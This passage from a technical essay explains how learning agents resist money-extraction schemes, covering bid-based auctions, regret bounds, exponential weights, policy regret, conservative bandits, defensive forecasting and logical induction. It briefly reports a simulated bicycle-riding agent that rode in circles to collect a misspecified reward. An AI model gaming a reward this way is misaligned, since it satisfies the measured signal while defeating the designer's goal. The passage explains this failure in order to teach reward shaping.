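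The first-place hypothesis can afford its bid of 0.2 from round 2 on. The safe hypothesis wins once its savings exceed 0.2, and until then those savings are just its allowance, (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)/*i*² after *n* rounds. So it has to wait until

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* > 0.2 × *i*²

In fifth place, it must wait until the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* passes 5, which takes 83 terms. In tenth place, the sum must pass 20, which takes 272,400,600 terms. Both counts come from sequence *A002387* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. For any other place *i*, the sum must pass 0.2*i*². The sum is close to ln *n* + 0.577, so the wait is about *e* raised to the power 0.2*i*² − 0.577.

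| Place of the safe hypothesis | Rounds before its first win | Loss in those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | $50 |
| 7 | about 10,000 | about $6,100 |
| 8 | about 203,000 | about $122,000 |
| 10 | about 272 million | about $163 million |

At one round per second, the tenth-place hypothesis would wait more than eight and a half years for its first win. It then pays slightly over 0.2, receives 0.5, and has enough left to bid its full promise in every later round. But the wait lowers the average payoff, which takes about 8 billion rounds to come within 0.01 of 0.5.

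During the wait, the agent receives 0.2 each round and estimates 0.2 in every round except the first, when it estimates 0. It never overestimates, so the bound of 24 units does not limit this loss. The safe hypothesis's promised payoff exceeds the agent's estimate in all those rounds, but the agent never tests it. The criterion allows this because the number of rounds is finite.

A designer who knows that refusing is safe can put the safe hypothesis first. That hypothesis then has an allowance of 1 for round 1, so it can bid 0.5 from round 2. The long waits arise when the learner has to find the safe strategy among many others and nobody knew in advance to place it early.

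A related line of work limits the shortfall over a finite number of rounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a setting in which a hypothesis describes the environment only partly, by giving a range of possible outcome distributions for each option. In each round, an adversary may choose any distribution in that range after seeing which option the learner took. An option's value is its worst-case average reward. The Simplified Adversarial Offer fits this setting well. The safe option is worth ½ and the risky option, which could pay 0, is worth 0, so the best guaranteed value is ½.

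The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and its shortfall after *T* rounds is

*T* × (best guaranteed value) − (expected total reward)

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a learner for a class of problems with linear rewards and constraints. Over *T* rounds, its total shortfall grows no faster than √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in *T* and the size of the problem. At that rate, playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round to roughly a tenth. No learner can improve on √*T* in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

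This speed requires the learner to know more. The true hypothesis must belong to a known class and stay the same in every round, and the learner must know in advance how many rounds it will play. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm solves them unless P = NP. A BRIA can face a different set of options every round and needs no true description of its environment, but in general there is no guarantee of how soon it will reach the floor.

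### What the reward has to record

The theorem guarantees a payoff only in whatever the reward measures. If an agent with cyclic preferences is rewarded by its satisfaction with each swap, it can meet the criterion perfectly and still pay each time it goes around the cycle.

Suppose the agent from the dean's office gets a reward of 0.6 whenever it swaps a contract for one it prefers, and 0.5 whenever it refuses. The reward does not include the $20 fee. Each swap is a separate round, and the seller always offers the contract that the agent prefers to the one it holds. After 300 rounds, the agent has gone round the cycle 100 times and paid $6,000, but its average reward is 0.6, which is above the floor of 0.5, so the theorem holds.

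The agent never receives a lower reward than it expected, so it has nothing to learn from. A hypothesis that recommends refusing and accurately predicts a reward of 0.5 never predicts more than the agent already expects. If it predicted 0.7 instead, each test would count against it, because refusing yields only 0.5. More rounds would only confirm that swapping is profitable.

Programmers have made the same mistake with learning machines. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of training a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

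Klassen's lecture slides show how this happens with simple numbers. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then gives a total of (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. An agent that weights all future rewards equally can repeat this forever and collect more than the 100 at the goal.

The remedy is to attach a number to each situation, called its potential, and to make the bonus equal to the change in potential. If later rewards count as much as present ones, the bonus for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ is

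*F* = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is the potential. A step forward that gains 3 now requires a step back to lose 3, so going back and forth earns (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2. Wiewiora (2003) states the general property: no cycle of situations yields a net benefit from such bonuses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the method and traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved that bonuses based on a potential do not change which strategies are best.

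No potential can reproduce the satisfaction of the dean's customer, because rewarding every swap would require C to be worth more than A, B more than C, and A more than B, which is impossible. Whatever values the designer chooses, the changes in potential over a full cycle add up to zero, so the customer still loses the $60 in fees.

Rewarding the learner only for money also removes the cycle, but it would then never buy anything it needed, because every purchase lowers its balance. A better reward is the change in the combined value of the agent's money and goods. This requires a consistent value for each good, so the designer has to give up the cyclic preferences before the agent can learn to avoid the money they lose it.

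### Trades that spoil later options

Even if the reward counts every cent, a seller can still exploit the learner over several rounds. Suppose refusing pays 0.5, and a seller offers a trade that pays 0.6 now but cuts the payoff for refusing to 0.1 for the next nine rounds. The agent can get at most 0.1 in each of those rounds. Then refusing pays 0.5 again, and the seller offers the same trade.

| | Round with the offer | Each of the next nine rounds | Average |
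|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of an agent that takes the trade | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Guaranteed payoff after its earlier choices | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Reward of an agent that always refuses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The agent that takes the trade averages (0.6 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.15. The theorem holds because it compares this with the average of the guarantees the agent actually faced, which is 0.14. It does not compare the agent with one whose earlier refusals kept the guarantee at 0.5, though a measure called policy regret makes comparisons of that kind.

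The agent gains 20 cents from the trade and then loses 80 cents in each of nine rounds, for a net loss of $7. It accepts each offer by its own standards and could have kept its money by refusing them all, so this is a money-extraction scheme in the full sense. Theorem 3's immunity covers what an agent can still save in the current round, given its earlier choices.

A BRIA also cannot learn to refuse this trade. Consider a hypothesis that recommends the trade and promises a reward of 0.6 whenever the trade is on offer, and promises 0.1 otherwise. Following its recommendations always yields the promised reward, so by the theorem the agent must earn at least as much as those promises on average. Refusing the trade gives only 0.5 in a round where the promise was 0.6. The agent can therefore refuse in at most a vanishing share of the rounds with an offer, and its average reward falls to 0.15.

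Oesterheld and colleagues chose this limitation when they defined the task as getting the highest reward in the current decision. In conversation with Filan, Oesterheld describes a blue box that gives a high reward immediately but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds. In the basic setting, the agent should still take it.

If the damage has a known end, the designer can treat each block of ten rounds as a single choice between plans for all ten rounds. Refusing every trade then guarantees an average of 0.5 per round, and the theorem applies to the plans. This stops working if a trade in one block can lower the payoffs in the next.

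The designer could instead subtract the later losses from the trade's reward. Taking the trade lowers the payoff by 0.4 in each of nine later rounds, so its reward would become 0.6 − 3.6 = −3. Once the designer had rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, a learner that looks only at the present would refuse the trade. Klassen's slides describe the ideal version, in which the potential of each situation equals the most an agent can earn from there. Learning is then easy, but someone has to know all these values before the learner starts.

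Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a hypothesis could promise the discounted total of present and future rewards, and that the auction could pay the winner gradually as the rewards arrive. Suppose each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Over the ten rounds, the trade is then worth about 1.15 and refusing it about 3.26, so an honest hypothesis for refusing would outbid an honest one for the trade. An agent would prefer the trade only if it valued a reward in the next round at less than about a fifth of the same reward now.

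Oesterheld thinks this design probably works but has not analysed it in detail. The main complication is that a hypothesis with a good long-term plan may not win every auction along the way. Fifty rounds into a hundred-round plan, the agent may have to test a bad hypothesis that bids high and does something else. The good hypothesis's first promise has to allow for such interruptions, so it must bid less than its plan would be worth if the agent carried it out in full.

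## Regret guarantees when refusing is one of the options

An older way to guarantee the safe payoff is to limit a learner's regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best single fixed option would have earned on the same sequence of payoffs. Suppose a learner chooses among *k* options in each of *n* rounds. Write *u*ₜ(*a*) for what option *a* pays in round *t*, and *c*ₜ for the option the learner takes. Then

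regret per round = (1/*n*) × [maxₐ Σ *u*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*c*ₜ)]

where both sums run over all *n* rounds. A learner has vanishing regret if this number goes to zero or below as *n* grows, whatever the payoffs are.

If refusing is one of the options and always pays 0.5, vanishing regret protects the learner from sellers:

1. The best fixed option earns at least 0.5 per round, because refusing every time would earn that.
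2. The learner's average is the best fixed option's average minus the regret per round, so in the limit it is at least 0.5.

A BRIA guarantees the same minimum payoff. A regret guarantee requires more, because regret is defined only if every option has a payoff in every round, including the options the learner did not take. But it also lets one calculate how fast the shortfall shrinks.

### From Hannan to a safety requirement

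In *Conditional Universal Consistency*, Fudenberg and Levine (1995) call this property universal consistency and credit David Blackwell (1956) and James Hannan (1957) with the first learning rules that have it. In matching pennies, for example, a universally consistent player earns on average at least as much as someone who knew from the start how often heads would come up overall.

Vanishing regret is a modest standard. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the player only has to win half the time, though anyone who noticed the pattern could win every time. Fudenberg and Levine address this by sorting the rounds into categories, using only what the player knows before choosing, such as the previous outcome. Their rule's regret vanishes within the categories, provided the number of categories grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

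In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham summarise two requirements that Fudenberg and Levine set for learning rules. Safety means earning at least the highest average that a player can guarantee against any opponent. Consistency means doing as well as the best response to the opponent's average play, if the opponent draws its moves independently from a fixed distribution. Universal consistency implies both. In matching pennies, a player can guarantee an average of ½ by tossing a coin. Always guessing the opponent's more common side would have earned at least ½, so a player with vanishing regret also averages at least ½ in the long run.

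### Why the learner has to randomise

An obvious learning rule is to take whichever option has the highest total payoff so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this "follow the leader" and shows that it can fail completely.

A seller can exploit a learner that always picks the option that would have earned the most so far, even when refusing is safe. Suppose payoffs are scaled so that 0 is a $1 loss and 0.5 is breaking even. The learner can refuse for 0.5 or take a trade whose payoff the seller sets, and it breaks ties in favour of the trade. In round 1 the totals are level, so the learner trades, and the seller makes the trade pay 0. In round 2 refusing leads by 0.5 to 0, so the learner refuses, and the seller makes the trade pay 1. The totals are level again at 1 each, and the pattern repeats. The learner loses $1 in every odd round and averages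 a payoff of 0.25 per round. Breaking ties the other way shifts the pattern by one round.

The rule fails here because it keeps switching. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, found that a rule of this type does keep its guarantees if it switches infrequently. But an adversary, meaning whoever sets the payoffs, can force constant regret on any learner that makes no random choices. Hartline's proof is short:

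1. The learner's next choice follows from its program and the past payoffs, so an adversary who has the program can work it out.
2. In each round, the adversary makes that choice pay 0 and every other option pay 1. The learner earns nothing.
3. With two or more options, the learner takes at least one of them in no more than half the rounds. That option pays 1 in all the other rounds, so it would have earned at least *n*/2. The regret per round is at least ½.

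In this proof the adversary controls the payoff of every option. When refusing always pays ½, a deterministic learner can avoid losing money by always refusing, but it cannot avoid regret. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the trade would pay 1 in rounds when the learner refuses it and 0 otherwise, so a learner that trades in a share *f* of the rounds earns (1 − *f*)/2 on average. It would have averaged ½ by always refusing and 1 − *f* by always trading at the same payoffs. Its regret is the larger of *f*/2 and (1 − *f*)/2, which is at least ¼. A BRIA that almost always refuses has regret near ½, although the seller takes almost nothing from it. Vanishing regret is sufficient to protect a learner from sellers, but not necessary.

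### Exponential weights

The standard randomised method is exponential weights. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a learning rate ε, it works as follows:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick an option at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After seeing what every option paid, multiply each option's weight by 1 + ε raised to the power of its payoff.
4. Return to step 2.

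If option *a* has paid *U*(*a*) in total so far, its weight is (1 + ε)^*U*(*a*), and the learner picks it with probability

(1 + ε)^*U*(*a*) / Σ_b (1 + ε)^*U*(*b*)

In an example from Hartline, ε is 1, so a payoff of 1 doubles an option's weight.

| Round | Option that pays 1 | Weights of A and B before the round | Chance of picking the option that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 and 1 | 1/2 |
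| 2 | A | 2 and 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | B | 4 and 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | B | 4 and 2 | 1/3 |

The learner expects to earn 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/5 + 1/3 = 1.7, while either fixed option earns 2. A learning rate of 1 is too high for such payoffs, because after two good rounds for A, the learner has only a 1/5 chance of choosing the option that pays in round 3.

Let *G* be the learner's expected earnings and *B* the total of the best fixed option. Then

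*G* ≥ (1 − ε)*B* − (ln *k*)/ε

One can prove this by following the total weight.

1. The total starts at *k*. If the learner's expected payoff in a round is *g*, the total grows by a factor of at most 1 + ε*g*, which is at most *e* to the power ε*g*. After all *n* rounds it is therefore at most *k* times *e* to the power ε*G*.
2. The best option alone has a weight of (1 + ε)^*B*, which cannot exceed the total.
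3. Taking logarithms gives *B* ln(1 + ε) ≤ ln *k* + ε*G*. Dividing by ε, and using the fact that ln(1 + ε)/ε is at least 1 − ε, gives the inequality.

Since *B* is at most *n*, the shortfall *B* − *G* is at most ε*n* + (ln *k*)/ε. A high learning rate raises the first term because the learner overreacts, and a low rate raises the second because it adapts slowly. The terms are equal when ε = √(ln *k*/*n*), and the expected regret per round is then at most

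2√(ln *k*/*n*)

For two options and 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.0083 and the bound is about 0.0167 per round, so the total shortfall is at most about 167. At $2 per unit of reward, a seller can take at most about $333 on average, or 3.3 cents a round. Over a million rounds, the limit is about $3,330 in total, or 0.33 cents a round.

The options can also be whole strategies, such as "take the trade in odd rounds". Because the bound depends only on the logarithm of *k*, using a million strategies raises the limit for 10,000 rounds from 167 to about 743. The safe strategy's position in the list doesn't matter, unlike in a BRIA's auction. However, the learner must run all million strategies in every round and find out what each would have earned.

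When a learner refuses a trade, it often never finds out what the trade would have paid. The algorithm EXP3 adapts exponential weights to this case by dividing each payoff it receives by the probability with which it chose that option, which keeps the estimates for rarely tried options unbiased. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives EXP3's total regret bound over *n* rounds with *k* options as √(7*nk* ln *k*), or about 312 for two options and 10,000 rounds.

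All these bounds hold even if the adversary knows the learner's program and its probabilities, as long as it doesn't know the outcome of the current draw. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always keep that outcome unpredictable. To predict it, an adversary would need to know the exact state of the machine and any outside input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. The researchers still find it odd for a theory of rational learning to depend on agents being unpredictable.

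### When low regret means low reward

Their main objection is that minimising regret can require an agent to minimise what it earns. They give a version of Newcomb's problem with two options, *a*₁ and *a*₂. If the agent takes *a*₁ with probability *p*, then *a*₁ pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and *a*₂ pays *p*/4 more.

| Probability *p* of taking *a*₁ | *a*₁ pays | *a*₂ pays | Agent's average reward | Regret |
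|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average reward is 1/4 + *p*/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)/4 and the regret is *p*²/4. Both rise with *p*, so the agent earns the most, 0.75, by always taking *a*₁, but has the least regret if it always takes *a*₂ and earns 0.25. An agent that uses exponential weights starts at *p* = 0.5. Because *a*₂ gives a higher reward in every round, its weight grows faster, so *p* falls towards 0 and the agent's reward falls from 0.5625 towards 0.25. A BRIA that makes no random choices does better because *a*₁ guarantees it 0.75.

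Oesterheld and colleagues have a second version of the problem in which *a*₁ and *a*₂ pay exactly the same for any given prediction. Every agent then has zero regret, whether it earns 1/4 or 3/4, so the regret criterion gives it no reason to choose the better policy. In the first version, a defender of regret can reply, as causal theorists do in the original Newcomb's problem, that the predictor merely rewards irrationality, since *a*₂ pays at least as much as *a*₁ for any given prediction. That reply does not help in the second version, where neither option pays more.

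The defender can also require only consistency, which concerns opponents whose moves are independent draws from a fixed distribution and so excludes predictors who respond to the agent. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) notes that Fudenberg and Levine reserved the phrase "the minimal learning property" for consistency. The example is a good reason not to require vanishing regret of every rational agent, but an agent that has it is still protected against sellers. If the agent could also refuse and receive 0.5, vanishing regret would keep its average from ending up below 0.5, though the agent still could not settle on *a*₁ and collect 0.75 every round.

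### Staying near the safe payoff at every moment

A bound on total regret after 10,000 rounds still allows heavy losses in the first hundred. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner whose earnings must never fall far below those of a default option. Its example is a fictional company, Zonlex, which wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any point.

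If the default option pays μ₀ per round and α is the permitted shortfall, the requirement after every round *t* is

total earned so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × *t*

The learner can explore only with the reward it has earned above the required minimum, which is (1 − α)μ₀*t* after *t* rounds. Suppose refusing is the default, with μ₀ = 0.5, and α is 10%. The learner's average reward must then stay at or above 0.45, so after *t* rounds its total can be at most 0.05*t* below what it would have earned by always refusing. Each refusal adds 0.05 to the surplus and a trade that earns 0 uses up 0.45, so it takes nine refusals to make up for one such trade.

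Wu and colleagues first assume that each option's payoffs vary randomly around a fixed mean. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts from the standard rule of picking the option with the highest plausible mean, given the results so far. Before following that rule, it checks whether it would stay within the budget even if the means were at the low end of the plausible range. If not, it takes the default.

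With high probability, this learner meets the requirement in every round. It incurs extra regret of order *KL*/(αμ₀), where *K* is the number of other options and *L* grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A simpler plan is to take the default until the budget can cover every possible later loss, but this multiplies the main part of the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that any learner must incur extra regret of order *K*/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if it only has to meet the requirement in the last round.

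Even if a seller chooses payoffs that do not vary around a fixed mean, the learner can meet the requirement with certainty by taking a trade only when its budget could cover a payoff of 0. But the extra regret in Wu and colleagues' bound then grows with 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 instead of 20, and they leave open whether a better method exists. Earlier work that they review shows that a learner with full information, meaning it sees every option's payoff, can keep its total shortfall against the default below a constant with almost no added regret against the best option.

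Setting α to zero would rule out any shortfall, but refusing would then add nothing to the budget, so the learner could never try a trade that might pay less than refusing. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to a default strategy that chooses a different action in each round, which suits a safe payoff that changes over time. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when choices affect later situations, going back to the default may not rebuild the budget immediately. That makes the method less reliable against trades that lower later safe payoffs.

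### Counting how the seller would have reacted

Ordinary regret does not count the harm from such trades because it compares the learner with an alternative that faces the same payoffs, including those the learner's own choices have spoiled. Arora and colleagues describe this as the adversary reacting to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes different ones. They point out that a learner could cheat by finding an action that makes every option pay badly from then on. Its regret would be low only because the alternatives looked as bad as its own choices.

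One trade from the previous section lowers the payoff for refusing over the next nine rounds. An agent that always accepts it averages 0.15. Refusing in those rounds would have paid 0.14, so the agent has no regret about not refusing, even though refusing from the start would have earned 0.5.

Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret as what the learner would have earned by taking the best fixed option from the start, with the adversary reacting to that choice, minus what the learner actually earned. In the example, the policy regret is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 per round.

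No learner can make policy regret vanish against every adversary. With two options, the learner chooses one of them in the first round with probability at least ½. An adversary who knows which one can set the reward for every option to 0 in all later rounds if the learner chooses it first, and to 1 otherwise. The learner then expects to miss at least half of the reward it could have earned by starting with the other option. Its ordinary regret from round 2 on is zero, because all options give the same reward.

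The option to refuse limits a learner's losses but does not guarantee low policy regret. Suppose refusing always pays 0.5, regardless of what happened before. After a first trade, one seller might pay 1 for every later trade. Another might impose a large loss on the first trade and pay 0 for every later one. The learner cannot tell these sellers apart before its first choice. If it always refuses, it keeps its money, but its policy regret against the generous seller is nearly 0.5 per round.

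Policy regret can vanish if the adversary has a limited memory, so that payoffs depend only on the current choice and the last *m* choices. Arora and colleagues' method repeats each choice for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*, and gives an ordinary learning algorithm only the average payoff of the batch. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current choice, so the rest of the batch shows what that choice pays when the learner sticks to it. If the ordinary algorithm has a total regret of at most *R*(*J*) after *J* rounds, the policy regret after *n* rounds is at most

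τ*R*(*n*/τ) + *nm*/τ + τ

With EXP3 as the ordinary algorithm and the best batch length, the regret bound over *n* rounds grows like *n* to the power 2/3, so cutting the bound per round to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds.

Suppose the seller offers the spoiling trade in every tenth round, so *m* is 9. With two options, a million rounds and batches of 322 rounds, the bound is about 84,000, or 0.084 per round. The learner therefore averages at least 0.416, compared with 0.15 for an agent that always takes the trade.

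Low policy regret and low ordinary regret can be incompatible. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Powers and Shoham use, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. Always cooperating earns 3 per round and has no policy regret. But defecting against those same opponent moves would have earned 1 more in every round, so the ordinary regret is 1 per round. To remove that regret, the learner has to defect almost always, which lowers its average payoff to about 1.

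A fixed memory limit is also restrictive in repeated games. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, observe that one early move can change what the opponents see and do long afterwards, even if each player remembers only a few rounds. Their measure of regret compares the learner with strategies that respond to past play, not just with fixed options. They prove that this regret can vanish only if the opponents' strategies and the comparison strategies have limited memory, and the comparison strategies do not change too much over time. One of their algorithms minimises this regret directly, but requires the opponents to change their strategies slowly.

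## Setting betting prices that a trader cannot exploit

The learners in the earlier sections could protect themselves by refusing an offer. An agent that must take every bet at the odds it posts can protect itself only by choosing those odds well. The agent that bought two bets on rain lost money because its odds were inconsistent on a single day. A forecaster whose odds are consistent on each day can still lose money if it updates them incorrectly when new evidence arrives.

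### A bookmaker who knows how the odds will change

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the barometer will fall overnight, and an 80% chance of rain if it does. Bayesian updating requires it to post 80% for rain once it sees the barometer fall. This forecaster follows a different rule and will post 60%. A bookmaker who knows the rule can make three trades:

1. In the evening, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a bet for $0.80 that pays $1 if it rains. The forecaster gets its money back if the barometer does not fall.
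2. The bookmaker also sells it a bet for $0.10 that pays $0.20 if the barometer falls.
3. If the barometer falls, the bookmaker buys back the bet on rain in the morning for $0.60.

The forecaster accepts each trade at its own odds, and loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought and sold back | −$0.20 | $0 |
| Bet on the barometer | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
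| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

If the evidence has probability *e* and the forecaster will post *q* where Bayesian updating requires a higher number *r*, the forecaster is certain to lose *e*(*r* − *q*) on a $1 bet. If *q* is higher than *r*, the bookmaker reverses the trades.

The bookmaker must choose that direction in the evening, before the evidence arrives, so it needs to know the forecaster's rule. If the forecaster moved to 90% instead of 60%, the forecaster would earn 20 cents from the same evening bets when the barometer fell. A forecaster that follows no fixed rule may post bad odds in the morning, but nobody can plan a sure profit from them the night before.

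*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) covers the case where the number of possible situations is finite and the agent's later beliefs are known for every piece of evidence. It shows that a scheme of this kind exists if and only if the agent's earlier probabilities are not a weighted average of its later ones.

A weaker condition requires only that the earlier probability of every event lie between its lowest and highest possible later probabilities, but an agent that meets it can still be exploited. In their example, an agent gives three situations A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90%. It will then learn whether C holds, and if not, it will give A 90% and B 10%. The agent values a bet that gains $1 in A and loses $9 in B at 10 cents, so it will buy the bet for 5 cents. If C is false, it then values the bet at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $9 = $0,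 so a bookmaker can buy it back for a cent, and the agent loses 4 cents. If C is true, the bet pays nothing and the agent loses 5 cents.

### Prices at which the gambler does not bet

The advantage changes sides if the forecaster knows the gambler's rule. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, study a game in which the gambler first announces how many tickets it would buy at each possible price. A ticket pays $1 if some event happens, and a negative number means that the gambler sells tickets. The forecaster then posts a price *p* between 0 and 1. If the gambler buys *S*(*p*) tickets, its capital changes by

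*S*(*p*) × (*y* − *p*)

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

If *S* is continuous, meaning that a small change in price never makes the stake jump, the forecaster can always stop the gambler's capital from growing:

- If the stake is zero at some price, it posts that price.
- If the gambler would buy at every price, it posts 1.
- If the gambler would sell at every price, it posts 0.

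There are no other cases, because a stake that varies continuously with price must be zero somewhere between a price where it is positive and a price where it is negative.

Take a gambler with the stake 0.6 − *p*.

| Price | Gambler's trade | Change in capital if the event happens | Change if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buys 0.1 tickets | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| 0.6 | None | $0 | $0 |
| 0.8 | Sells 0.2 tickets | −$0.04 | +$0.16 |

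At 0.6 the gambler's capital stays the same whatever happens, whereas at any other price one of the two outcomes would give it a profit. A gambler with the stake 1.5 − *p* buys at every price, so the forecaster posts 1. The gambler then pays $0.50 for half a ticket that can return at most $0.50.

The forecaster needs no knowledge of the event and assumes nothing about how it comes about. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits the result to Takemura in 2004 and states it for more than two outcomes, such as any temperature within a fixed range.

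Prices that a gambler cannot exploit can still be useless as forecasts. If the gambler tests only whether the forecasts are right on average, the forecaster can post 1 whenever the event has happened more often than its forecasts implied, and 0 whenever it has happened less often. The sum of its forecasts then stays within 1 of the number of times the event has happened, even though every forecast is 0 or 1.

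A gambler who bets against errors near each price forces better forecasts, so that the event happens on about 30% of the days when the price is about 0.3. Vovk and colleagues tried a forecaster of this kind on 1,000 simulated coin tosses. Its prices were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which follows the proportion of heads so far. When they added 1,000 tails, the prices fell fairly quickly. When they then added 1,000 heads, the prices rose again but paused around 0.5.

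Continuity matters because a gambler whose stake jumps as the price changes can defeat any forecaster that makes no random choices. Suppose the gambler buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price. If the event happens exactly when the price is below 0.5, as in a construction by the statistician Philip Dawid, the gambler makes at least 50 cents in every round.

A little randomness removes almost all of this profit. If the forecaster posts 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, and the outcome does not depend on which it draws, the gambler gains only 1 cent a round on average. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) extends this to the general case by letting the forecaster also bet against its own random number generator. The forecaster can then ensure that either the gambler's capital stays bounded or the forecaster's winnings against the generator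 grow without limit. Unlimited winnings would show that the generator is not random.

A forecaster can also deal with many gamblers by adding up their stakes and treating the total as a single gambler's. Suppose the gamblers start with $1 between them and none may go into debt. The total never grows, so no gambler can ever hold more than $1, and one who started with a cent can multiply it by at most 100.

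### Pricing mathematical statements

A gambler may know more mathematics than the forecaster has had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the market idea to this case. Each day, the forecaster posts a price for a share in each statement of a formal language, such as "the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of π is a 7". A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements.

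The traditional ban on Dutch books is too strict for a forecaster that does not know every logical fact. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the forecaster does not. The paper therefore limits both the traders and what counts as exploitation.

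A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day *n* gives the number of shares of each statement to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down the strategy for day *n* in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

A trader may hold shares in statements that the theorem prover has not yet settled. To value these shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. Each labelling gives the trader a net worth. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these labellings, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

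Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader can lose at most $4.50 before then. Afterwards every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and keeps gaining 50 cents a day. This trader exploits the market because it gains without limit while risking only a limited loss. A trader that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100, then 1,000 and so on, may also grow rich, but it does not count as an exploiter if its possible loss grows with every batch.

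A trader can exploit the market without ever collecting its gains. Suppose nobody can prove or refute some statement, and its price starts at 50 cents and halves every day. A trader who buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total, yet after *n* days the shares would be worth *n* dollars if the statement were true. The possible gain has no limit, so the trader exploits the market. To prevent this, the market must keep a statement's price from approaching zero unless a refutation exists.

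### Finding prices that withstand every efficient trader

The construction combines all the efficiently computable traders into one, then sets prices against that one much as a defensive forecaster would.

1. List the traders by pairing every program with every possible time limit. If a program does not produce a valid strategy in time, treat it as making no trade that day.
2. For each trader and each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, make a copy that scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than its budget.
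3. Add up the trades of all the copies. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*) and joins on day *k*. With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. On day *n*, search for prices at which the combined trade would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Prices that the combined trader cannot exploit always exist. The proof uses a rule that raises each statement's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit. A computer can find prices close enough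 to these by trying one candidate after another.

The combined trader's gains over all days add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would have unlimited possible gains. The combined trader holds a fixed share of that copy and can lose at most $2 on the rest, so its own possible gains would also be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit.

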